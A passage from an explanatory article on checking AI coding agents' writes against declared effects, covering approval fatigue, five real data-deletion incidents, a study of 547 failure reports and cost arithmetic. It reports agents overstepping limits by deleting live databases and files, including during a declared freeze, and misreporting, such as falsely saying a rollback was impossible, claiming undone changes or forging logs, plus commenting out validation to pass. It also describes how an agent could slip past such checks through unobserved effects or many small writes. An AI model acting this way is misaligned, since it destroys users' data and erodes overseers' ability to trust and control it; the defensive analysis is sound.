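Details like these help the agent as well as the employee. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, naming the broken rule and adding a hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated fewer of them. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

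### People who approve by habit

Several responses to a halt end by asking a person for approval, and people often approve such requests without reading them. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

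An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check as part of its product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee handling real accounts. But the decline during a session suggests that frequent prompts reduce attention.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 working developers who use coding agents, supports the same conclusion. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so awareness of the risk may not be enough to change the habit. Repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, so a program shouldn't treat it as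 permission to stop asking.

Approval prompts often don't show users what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line.

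People seem to review an agent's proposed actions more closely when they can see the whole task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change of mind, so the comparison is only suggestive.

For Alder, the program should therefore handle changed data and simple command errors without asking the employee. If the scope would grow, the program should show the employee the 3,657 accounts that aren't on the closing list and let them either send a new list or cancel the job. It shouldn't offer an "approve" button, because the employee could then accept 3,871 accounts with one click, without providing a new source for the number.

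## Five accidents and what the check would have done

The Alder job is invented, and researchers planted the errors in many of the experiments so far. Real accidents are a harder test, because nobody designed them to suit the check. In each of the five cases below, an AI agent deleted data that its user wanted to keep.

None of these agents declared its expected effects, so the declarations and probes in this section are reconstructions. Hindsight makes the check look more effective, because anyone who knows that a folder contained links will think of a probe that looks for links. One way to allow for this is to look in each case for a sensible version of the check that would not have prevented the accident. The facts come mainly from the users' public posts, as other outlets reported them.

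### 48,218 files behind a link

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which is no longer online. The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Most of the work went well, but while rebuilding a test environment, the agent came across junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to a folder elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, so the deletion passed through them into the live files. The developer also lost the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions.

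Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the developer had told the agent to change only the copy and leave the original alone, but adds that nobody has independently verified the account.

With an invented path and count, the declaration might have been:

```
operation:    delete
target:       C:\work\test
count:        310 files
unchanged:    every file outside C:\work\test
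```

Whether a probe would have exposed the error depends on how it lists the files:

| How the probe lists the files | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't follow junctions | 310 files, all in the test folder | Match, and the deletion goes ahead |
| It follows junctions and keeps the paths as they appear | 48,528 files, all apparently in the test folder | Mismatch in the count only |
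| It follows junctions and looks up each file's real location | 48,528 files, 48,218 of them outside the test folder | Mismatch in the count and the locations |

It is easy to write a probe that doesn't follow junctions, since many programs skip links when they list files. Even a probe that does follow them can fail. If the agent had taken its expected count from the same kind of listing, it would have declared 48,528 files, and only the files' real locations would have revealed the error. The check would have stopped this deletion if the probe followed links the way the deletion did and compared real locations.

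Renaming the test folder would have been safer than deleting it, because renaming leaves the junctions inside unchanged and doesn't touch the files they point to. The developer could have built the new environment next to the old one and deleted the old one later, although that deletion would have needed the same probe.

### A folder named "~"

Docker, a company that sells isolated environments for coding agents, describes an accident that a user reported on GitHub on November 28, 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder whose name was a single tilde. Later it tried to remove the folder with this command:

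```
rm -rf ~
```

In a Unix shell, an unquoted tilde on its own stands for the user's home directory. The shell made that substitution before the deletion program started, so the command deleted the home directory instead of the stray folder.

A count would not have helped, because the command deletes one folder in either case. The path would have shown the difference. With an invented user name:

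```
declared:   /home/user/project/~
command:    rm -rf ~
probe:      printf '%s\n' ~
result:     /home/user
```

The probe passes the same argument to a command that only prints it, so the shell makes the same substitution. This is safe for a tilde, but some arguments contain a command that the shell would run during the probe, so the checking program has to reject those first.

A probe could have missed the error if it had been written in one of the many programming languages that treat a tilde in a file name as a normal character. It would have found the small stray folder and reported a match, and the shell would then have deleted the home directory.

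On December 8, 2025, another user reported a similar loss. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran this:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

Here the tilde did mean the home directory, and nobody knows why the agent included it. If the agent had planned to delete three folders and added the fourth by accident, its declaration would have exposed the mistake. If it had planned to delete all four, only a limit from the request, such as "nothing outside this repository", would have helped.

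Permission prompts are not a reliable substitute for the check. Docker also describes a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code started deleting files from the root of developer Mike Wolak's file system. Wolak had not turned the prompts off, but the permission system failed to detect what the command would expand to.

### One volume, exactly as declared

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes founder Jeremy Crane's account at length.

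The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, with a single request. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume. The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

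Suppose the agent had declared that it would delete one volume and had given the volume's ID. A probe would have found exactly one volume with that ID, so the count and the identity would both have matched.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event is not a record of what caused its action, but this one suggests what a fuller declaration would have contained:

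| Field | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes deleted | 1 | 1 |
| Environment affected | staging | staging guess wrong: live database affected |
| Backups deleted | 0 | all backups on the volume |

Only the last two rows could have stopped the request. To fill them in, the checking program would have had to ask Railway which environments used the volume and what was stored on it. The published accounts don't show whether Railway offered such a query. If it didn't, the program should have treated the answer as unknown and halted.

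The check could also have stopped the deletion without a probe. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so a declaration drawn from the task would have allowed no deletions. A summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the accident to a misinterpretation of the task. If that is right, it is another reason not to let the agent write the declaration alone.

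Crane blames Railway more than Cursor and wants access tokens that can be limited in scope. A token valid only for staging would probably have prevented this deletion, whatever the agent expected to happen.

### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change.

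An accurate prediction would have been no protection here. The agent could have declared every row it was about to delete, and a probe could have confirmed every one. During a freeze, the set A of allowed changes is empty, so the rule that all changes O must lie within A becomes

O ⊆ ∅, which holds only if O = ∅

Any write during the freeze breaks this rule, however well the agent describes it. The program only needs to look up whether the freeze is in force, but it also has to enforce the freeze outside the agent's instructions, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the database. In Lemkin's case, the agent could evidently still write.

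Replit responded with measures of this kind, introducing automatic separation of development and live databases and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted live data. If the agent had declared "development database" as its target, the check might have found a mismatch even without a freeze.

After the deletion, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the database. Lemkin recovered the data himself and told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. A claim that data is permanently lost should also prompt a probe, such as a query that lists the available backups. Otherwise a user may rebuild records that still exist, or overwrite the copy that could have restored them.

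### Page numbers in old lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported the incident on November 6, 2026. Baude wrote in a post, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces, that Claude had "deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus".

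Claude reported the deletion before Baude noticed it, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). Claude named the files and asked whether he could restore them through Dropbox or wanted it to try. It had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox.

This is the easiest of the five declarations to write:

```
operation:    update
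target:       the old lecture notes
new values:   corrected page numbers
deletions:    0
unchanged:    every other file, including the syllabus
```

The expected number of deletions was zero however many page numbers were wrong, since updating a page number doesn't require deleting a file. The result was also a mismatch because the changes Baude asked for never happened. A rule that only required the page numbers to be right would have caught the missing edits but not the deletions.

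Whether the check would have prevented the deletion depends on how it happened, which is still unknown. Cross notes that neither the model nor the interface it used has become public. If Claude issued a separate command to delete the files, the check could have stopped it, but if it ran a script that deleted them while converting or moving documents, a probe might have detected only a request to run a script.

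A held write would have covered both possibilities. Claude could have worked on a copy of the folder, and a program could have compared the copy with the original before replacing anything. The comparison would have shown missing files and no corrected page numbers, whatever command or script was responsible. This would have required denying Claude write access to the original.

### What 547 reported failures suggest

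These five accidents drew attention partly because they were dramatic, so they don't show what share of agents' failures the check could catch. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is a better source. It starts from 16,586 reports on the public GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures during ordinary, well-intentioned use. They rated the severity of 326 as high or critical.

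The researchers gave many reports more than one label, so the counts below overlap. The last column is an estimate based on their definitions and examples, not a finding of the study.

| Type of failure | Reports | Could the check reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | If the instruction limits what may change |
| Destructive operations | 134 | Yes, if the deletion goes beyond the declaration |
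| Getting around access controls | 100 | Sometimes, but permissions suit this better |
| Forgetting earlier context | 89 | If the forgotten limit is in the declaration |
| Unsupported claims of having done something | 86 | Afterwards, by comparing the claim with the data |
| Forged evidence, such as invented logs | 53 | Afterwards, if the real record is available |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | Only if the program also checks outgoing data |
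| Insecure code | 41 | No, the edit can match its declaration |
| Damage to the computer's setup | 24 | If the damaged parts are under observation |
| Data corruption | 10 | Yes, by comparing values |

The check applies most clearly to destructive operations (134 reports), damage to the setup (24), data corruption (10) and buying too much computing capacity (2). A report can have more than one of these labels, so the 170 labels cover 134 reports if every report with one of the three smaller labels also involves a destructive operation, and 170 if there is no overlap. On this count, the check is relevant to between 24% and 31% of the reports.

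Adding broken instructions raises the range to 221 to 391 reports, or 40% to 71%. The true figure is probably well below the top, because many instructions concern how an agent should work rather than which data it may change. "Relevant" also doesn't mean that the check would have prevented the failure. PocketOS would be classed as a destructive operation, but a check of the count and the ID would have let it through.

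One report shows how much can depend on the kind of failure. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it not to modify any existing code, only to add new code. Three things went wrong:

- The agent changed an existing configuration file, and the system failed to start. A declaration of "0 existing lines changed or removed" would have exposed this as soon as a program compared the old and new files.
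- The agent claimed to have undone the change when it had not. The same comparison would have contradicted the claim.
- The agent added a library that didn't work in that environment, and the live service crashed. The new lines were additions, as the developer had requested, so the check would have accepted them. Only a test run could have revealed the problem.

The study doesn't measure how often agents fail, because it has no count of the tasks that went well. People are also more likely to report a lost project than a small mistake, and current models are much more capable than Sonnet 4.5. But the study does show that destructive operations had received little attention, since they appeared in none of the 185 earlier research papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed.

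### Harmful writes that pass

A miss is a harmful or wrong action that passes the check. The accidents and the reports suggest that this can happen in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

**The agent pursues the wrong goal consistently.** The PocketOS agent set out to delete a volume and did so. A declaration written by the agent would have repeated the error, just as an agent that mistakes Alderbrook for a branch of Alder declares 231 accounts. In a subtler case reported in the study, a coding agent resolved an error by commenting out the failing validation code so that it no longer ran. A declaration of "one file changed, validation code commented out" would have matched the edit. More accurate probes won't help with such errors. The expectation has to come from someone who knows what the change is for.

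**The effect lies outside the observation boundary.** The study describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small set of development data. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated other services. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400, for a setup that should have cost about $30. A declaration of "one database created" would have matched the result, so the check would not have halted the agent. The cost was easy to look up beforehand, but the check would have covered it only if the declaration had a field for it. A check made after the write would miss the cost for the same reason.

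**Many small writes add up.** If the agent in the junctions case had deleted its files one at a time, it could have made 48,218 declarations of "one file deleted", and every count would have matched. The same can happen with values. Suppose a rule allows price changes of up to 5%, and an agent raises a price by 4% ten times. Each step passes, but the total increase is

1.04¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 48%

The program should therefore also compare the current state with the state at the start of the task. If O₁ to Oₙ are the sets of changes from n writes, the condition for the whole task is

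O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ ⊆ A

where A is the set of changes that the task allows. This still misses changes that build up over several tasks. In another report from the study, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long debugging session, and the developer lost 23 days of work. If the agent did this in many edits, each one could have looked like ordinary tidying.

**The write takes a route that nobody checks.** A program that inspected only database commands would have missed the agent's request at PocketOS, because it went to the cloud provider and not to the database. A script's writes also go unchecked if the program inspects only the command that starts the script. As with Alder's emails, the remedy is for the checking program to hold the only credentials that allow a write. Isolated environments like the ones Docker sells help, since a command inside one can't reach files that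 the user hasn't shared with it.

None of the five accidents shows an agent misstating its action on purpose. Al Hasan and Biswas label 86 reports "deception", but they define the term by the agent's unsupported claims and make no claim about intent. Lemkin thought that Replit's agent might not have known about the rollback.

If an agent deliberately misstates something, the check is only as strong as the parts the agent can't influence. A false count does little harm if the program takes the actual count from the database and the expected count from a closing list. A false reason for an action is much harder to detect, because the database doesn't record why someone wanted a change. An agent that knows which effects the program observes could also look for effects that the program doesn't observe. The check is designed to catch mistakes, so a company worried about deliberate misconduct also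 needs strict permissions and separate monitoring of the agent's behavior.

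## Weighing the cost and choosing which actions to check

Preventing any one of those five deletions would have justified a great many checks. But most checks will be on writes that are correct. Checking uses machine time and tokens, causes false halts, and leads agents to leave some tasks undone. It also takes work to write the declarations and the observers (the programs that record what a write changed).

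### Machine time and tokens

An ordinary program can check an action in milliseconds, while a language model takes many seconds to review one:

| Check | Median time |
|---|---|
| StateMirror, testing a coding agent's assumptions | 1.50 ms |
| Three language models judging the same actions | 14.51 to 17.73 s |
| Althoubi's check of shell commands | 2.55 ms |
| EffectMatch on 18 business tasks | 1.08 ms added, for 4.35 times the direct time |
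| EffectMatch's check of the observation boundary in PostgreSQL | 29.13 ms with it, 13.29 ms without |

The ratio of 4.35 sounds high only because the business tasks took less than a millisecond without the check. The boundary check is slower because it opens two new database connections. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, comparing the declared and actual changes took a median of only 2.92 ms for 500 changes.

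Some checks take much longer than the median. StateMirror needed more than 300 ms for one action in 20, and 11.7 seconds for the slowest. The first time Althoubi's program encounters a tool, it has to read the tool's help text, which can take almost three seconds. Even so, the agent in the live runs by Shan and colleagues took about 13 seconds per step, so an extra 30 ms would hardly matter. A model judge would roughly double the time per step, and the three judges also used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action.

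A check can also save time by stopping an action that would have failed anyway. StateMirror blocked at least one action in 79 of 475 runs. In those 79, blocking cut the average time by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and the tokens by 11.8%, from 805,000 to 710,000. Averaged over all 475 runs, that saves about 19 seconds and 16,000 tokens per run. A check on harmful writes is unlikely to bring the same savings, because a command that deactivates the wrong accounts doesn't fail, and stopping it creates extra work for the agent.

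None of these figures includes the tokens an agent would use to write declarations. StateMirror and Althoubi's program don't use declarations, and the EffectMatch timings leave out all model calls. Those timings also leave out delays to other programs that need the tables EffectMatch has locked.

The closest available evidence is from *Memory in the Loop* (2026), which found that making agents restate known facts in their replies raised total token use by 7% to 40%. Most of the increase was in output tokens, for which providers charged six to eight times as much as for input tokens. One model used about eight output tokens per fact. At that rate, writing out Alder's 214 account numbers would take about 1,700 output tokens each time. The agent should therefore only name the closing list and let the checking program copy the numbers from it.

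### Why most halts may be false

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 1,000 writes and 1% of them are bad. The check catches 90% of the bad writes and falsely halts 5% of the good ones.

| | Halted | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad writes | 9 | 1 |
| 990 good writes | about 50 | about 940 |

The check classifies about 95% of writes correctly, but about 85% of its halts stop good writes, because good writes are much more common than bad ones.

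False halts also add up over a long task. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in 30 good writes is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

An agent that runs overnight would therefore usually have halted by morning and be waiting for someone. To keep the chance of this below 10%, the check could falsely halt no more than about 0.35% of good writes.

In practice, false halts often share a cause, such as a column that records when each row last changed. When they do, they are less evenly spread than the formula assumes, and correcting the declaration once can prevent many of them.

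Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a write to pass a model judge as well as a fixed test can't increase misses but can increase false halts. If each check independently halts 5% of good writes, together they halt 9.75%, or about 97 of the 990.

### False alarms in 200 Java projects

Software engineers have had this problem with much older tools. In *How Good Are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) monitored the tests of 200 open-source Java projects. They used 182 handwritten rules about correct use of Java's standard library and 17 rules that a program had inferred from recordings of running software. Monitoring all the handwritten rules added an average of 12.5 seconds to a project's tests, which was fast enough.

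The researchers inspected 652 violations of the handwritten rules and could classify 640. Of these, 110 pointed to real bugs and 530 (82.8%) were false alarms. For the inferred rules, 186 of 190 (97.9%) were false alarms. The bugs were worth finding, since the projects' developers had already fixed 74 of the 95 that the researchers reported.

These percentages are shares of alarms, so they are comparable to the 85% in the invented example, not to the 5%, which is a share of correct actions. They don't predict how often a check on an agent's writes would be wrong.

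The rule that programs broke most often requires them to check whether a list has another item before fetching it. This check is often unnecessary, for instance when the program has just confirmed that the list isn't empty. Of 154 classified violations of this rule, 150 were harmless. Other rules prohibited pointless but safe actions, such as closing a file twice.

A declaration for one job avoids some of this because it doesn't have to fit every program. The Alder declaration lists the accounts for that job, so no other client's exceptions can make it wrong. But a company will probably reuse parts of its declarations, such as "no write may change the notifications table", and a reused rule can be wrong in the same way as the Java rules.

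Most of the false alarms came from rules that found few or no real bugs. Of the 42 handwritten rules whose violations the researchers inspected, 31 produced only false alarms. Without those and the rule about lists, the remaining 10 would still have found 106 of the 110 real bugs, with 100 false alarms instead of 530. Nobody knew in advance which rules to drop, but a company can learn which of its own to drop by recording the outcome of every halt. Legunsen and colleagues noticed that rules with very many violations were almost always useless.

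### Tasks left undone

A halted agent may abandon a task it could have finished. How often this happens seems to depend on where the check is.

Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested this on simulated customer service for a bank. The agent had to verify a customer's identity before changing any data. One version of the software blocked each write until the agent had done so. Another moved the agent through fixed phases, such as verification and execution, and offered only the tools for the current phase. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

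| Software | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized write | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.2% | 4.3% | $0.0091 |
| Check on each write | 49.0% | 0% | $0.0224 |
| Fixed phases | 20.0% | 4.4% | $0.0155 |

The check on each write stopped every unauthorized write without reducing the number of completed tasks (the difference between 46.2% and 49.0% could be chance). The fixed phases did worse on both measures because the software sometimes misidentified the agent's phase, then withheld tools the agent needed or allowed a write too early.

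Written instructions also reduced task completion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they lowered the share of completed tasks from 25.0% to 15.6%, while reducing the share of tasks with an unauthorized write from 41.7% to 15.6%.

Checking each write more than doubled the cost per task, mainly because some conversations became longer. The increase was 1.3 cents per task, or about 0.3 cents per write.

*ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that tests a precondition and a postcondition for every tool call. The system rejected 29.4% of the calls on a difficult benchmark, yet agents with these tests completed more tasks than agents without them. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate across three task groups was 57.0% with both tests and 37.6% with neither. The system could try another tool after a rejection, so a halt did little harm.

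An agent can therefore halt often and still finish its tasks if it can recover by itself. Identity verification is an easy case because the agent knows exactly what to do next. An agent that has to wait for an employee to explain six unlisted accounts can't recover so easily, and no study described here measured how many tasks such halts would leave unfinished.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth running on a type of write if the losses it prevents exceed what it costs:

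p·r·L > c + H[p·r + f(1 − p)]

The symbols mean:

- p is the share of writes that are bad.
- r is the share of bad writes that the check catches.
- L is the average loss from a bad write that goes through.
- c is the cost of checking one write.
- H is the average cost of a halt, including the delay and any employee's time.
- f is the share of good writes that the check falsely halts.

The left side is the average loss prevented per write. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a write is halted, rightly or wrongly. The rule assumes that a correct halt prevents the whole loss and that a mistaken halt costs the same as a correct one.

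In the example with 1,000 writes, suppose a check costs 1 cent and a halt costs $5. Then

0.009 L > 0.01 + 5 × (0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.3025

so the check pays for itself if a bad write costs more than about $34 on average. Almost all of this comes from halts. If the check itself were free, the break-even loss would still be $32.50.

Changing one figure at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Break-even loss |
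|---|---|
| None | $34 |
| The check catches every bad write | $31 |
| The check falsely halts 2.5% of good writes, not 5% | $20 |
| A halt costs 50 cents because the agent fixes the problem itself | $4 |
| Only 0.1% of writes are bad, not 1% | $294 |

Halving the false halts lowers the break-even point far more than catching the last tenth of the bad writes does. Making halts quick and easy to resolve lowers it most, which is a good reason to let the agent repair simple errors without asking anyone.

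Human review can be expensive. In the Java study, each reviewer spent between 4 and 54 minutes on a violation, and inspecting violations and reporting bugs took over 1,200 hours in total. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, a halt would cost between $4 and $54, and the break-even loss would be between $27 and $352. The reviewers didn't know the projects, so an employee who wrote the closing list should be much faster.

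The last row of the table matters because models are improving. A check is less useful when the agent makes fewer of the errors the check is meant to catch, as Wang found with GPT-5.6 Sol's final reports. But companies also give better agents larger jobs, so the loss from each remaining error may grow.

The same arithmetic can show whether to add a less reliable test to a reliable one. Althoubi's tests for syntax errors and missing programs caused no false alarms, but the test of command options did. The following estimates use the rates Althoubi measured, including the lower false-alarm rate of 7.0% for the options test, and assume that 1% of commands are bad and the other costs are unchanged. The first two tests would pay for themselves if a bad command caused a loss of more than $7. The options test would be worth adding only if the loss exceeded about $81. Below that, the options test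 could still issue warnings, which cost much less than halts.

A company has to estimate r and f, and published figures can mislead. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defective checks in released agent software that had already passed review. After they repaired the checks, they saw no wrong acceptances in 209 tests, but the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of cases with new kinds of fault. If the checks in the example caught 76.7% of bad writes instead of 90%, the break-even loss would rise only to $39, but misses would more than double, from 1 to 2.3 per 1,000 writes.

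### The work of writing declarations

The rule so far covers only the overhead of each write. Someone also has to create the application rules, probes and observers before the first check can run.

Complete formal specifications take a lot of work. In *Experience Report on Formally Verifying Parts of OpenJDK's API with KeY* (2018), specifying and trying to prove parts of Java's standard library took four person-months and produced 175 lines of specification, 50% more than the code they described. A declaration is much simpler, but its supporting software can still be large. StateMirror has about 5,800 lines of code, mostly for Python projects, and supporting another programming language would require new tests.

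Let D be the cost of this preparation and N the number of writes that will use it. The check pays for itself overall if

N × (p·r·L − c − H[p·r + f(1 − p)]) > D

Suppose preparation takes 40 hours at $60 an hour, so D is $2,400, and a bad write costs $100. With the other figures from the example, the check saves a net of about 60 cents per write and recovers D after about 4,000 writes.

This favours operations that a company performs often, such as deactivating accounts, and tools that many companies share. For a rare operation, an employee can write a short declaration by hand and a general tool can do the comparison. The preparation then takes a few minutes, which is easy to justify if the write is large or permanent.

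### Choosing which writes to check

No company will know all these values for every type of write. Three properties give a reasonable first estimate: whether someone can reverse the write, how many objects it changes, and how well the program can observe the write's effects.

**Reversibility** affects the loss most. Chen and colleagues distinguish local changes, which a program can roll back only within the transaction that contains them, from effects that other people or systems can see. For example, deactivating an account is fully reversible before the transaction commits. Afterwards, an employee can reactivate the account, but the customer has already been locked out.

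The break-even rule shouldn't exempt irreversible writes from checking, because nobody can estimate their average loss well. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted only one volume. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) takes a similar position on agents that guess the result of one step so they can start the next early. It forbids this for actions such as sending an email or charging a card, however good the expected value looks, because that calculation counts only wasted work as a loss. An automatic comparison with the declaration takes little enough compute to run on every email, so a person doesn't have to review each one.

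**The number of objects** multiplies the loss. If wrongly deactivating one account costs $10 in support work (an invented figure), the loss from a single-account write is below the $34 threshold, but the loss from the command that included Alderbrook's 17 accounts would have been $170. The program should count objects across the whole task, including dependent objects.

**Observability** determines how many bad writes the check can catch. If so few effects are observable that the check catches only 30% of bad writes, the break-even loss in the example rises from $34 to $91. A reviewer who has only a sample of the data can't run a probe and has to predict what a command will affect. *MongoBench* (2026) tests whether language models can make such predictions for database queries, because an agent sometimes has to judge a query before it runs on live data. For a destructive write, using a transaction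 or a draft, where a program can observe the effects, is safer than relying on a prediction.

Together, the three properties suggest this choice:

| Type of write | If the program can see the effects before they become permanent | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, few objects | Put the old value or version number in the command | Keep a log and correct errors later |
| Reversible, many objects | Use a full declaration, probes and a held write | Start with a small batch and compare the results |
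| Irreversible, any number | Use a full declaration and hold or draft the write, and send unexplained mismatches to a person | Let a person decide, or don't give the agent permission |

For writes in the top row, a condition inside the command adds almost no time. In one PostgreSQL test by Zheng and colleagues, a deletion with a simple condition took a median of 2.10 ms. Adding a check for references and a lock raised the median to 2.31 ms.

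The writes in Alder's job need different checks. Adding a comment to the employee's request needs only an old-value check. Deactivating 214 accounts needs a full declaration and a held write. Sending the closing notices and deleting the contact addresses can't be undone, so the program should create the notices as drafts and delay the deletion.

A company can replace the invented percentages with its own by first running the check without halting anything. StateMirror has a mode that records warnings and lets every action proceed. This mode is suitable only for reversible writes, since an irreversible mistake would go through with just a warning. From the warnings, the company can count how many good writes the check would have halted and see which rules were responsible. If the check would have halted none of 1,000 good writes, the true rate of false halts is probably below 0.3%, which is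 low enough for most 30-write tasks to finish without one.
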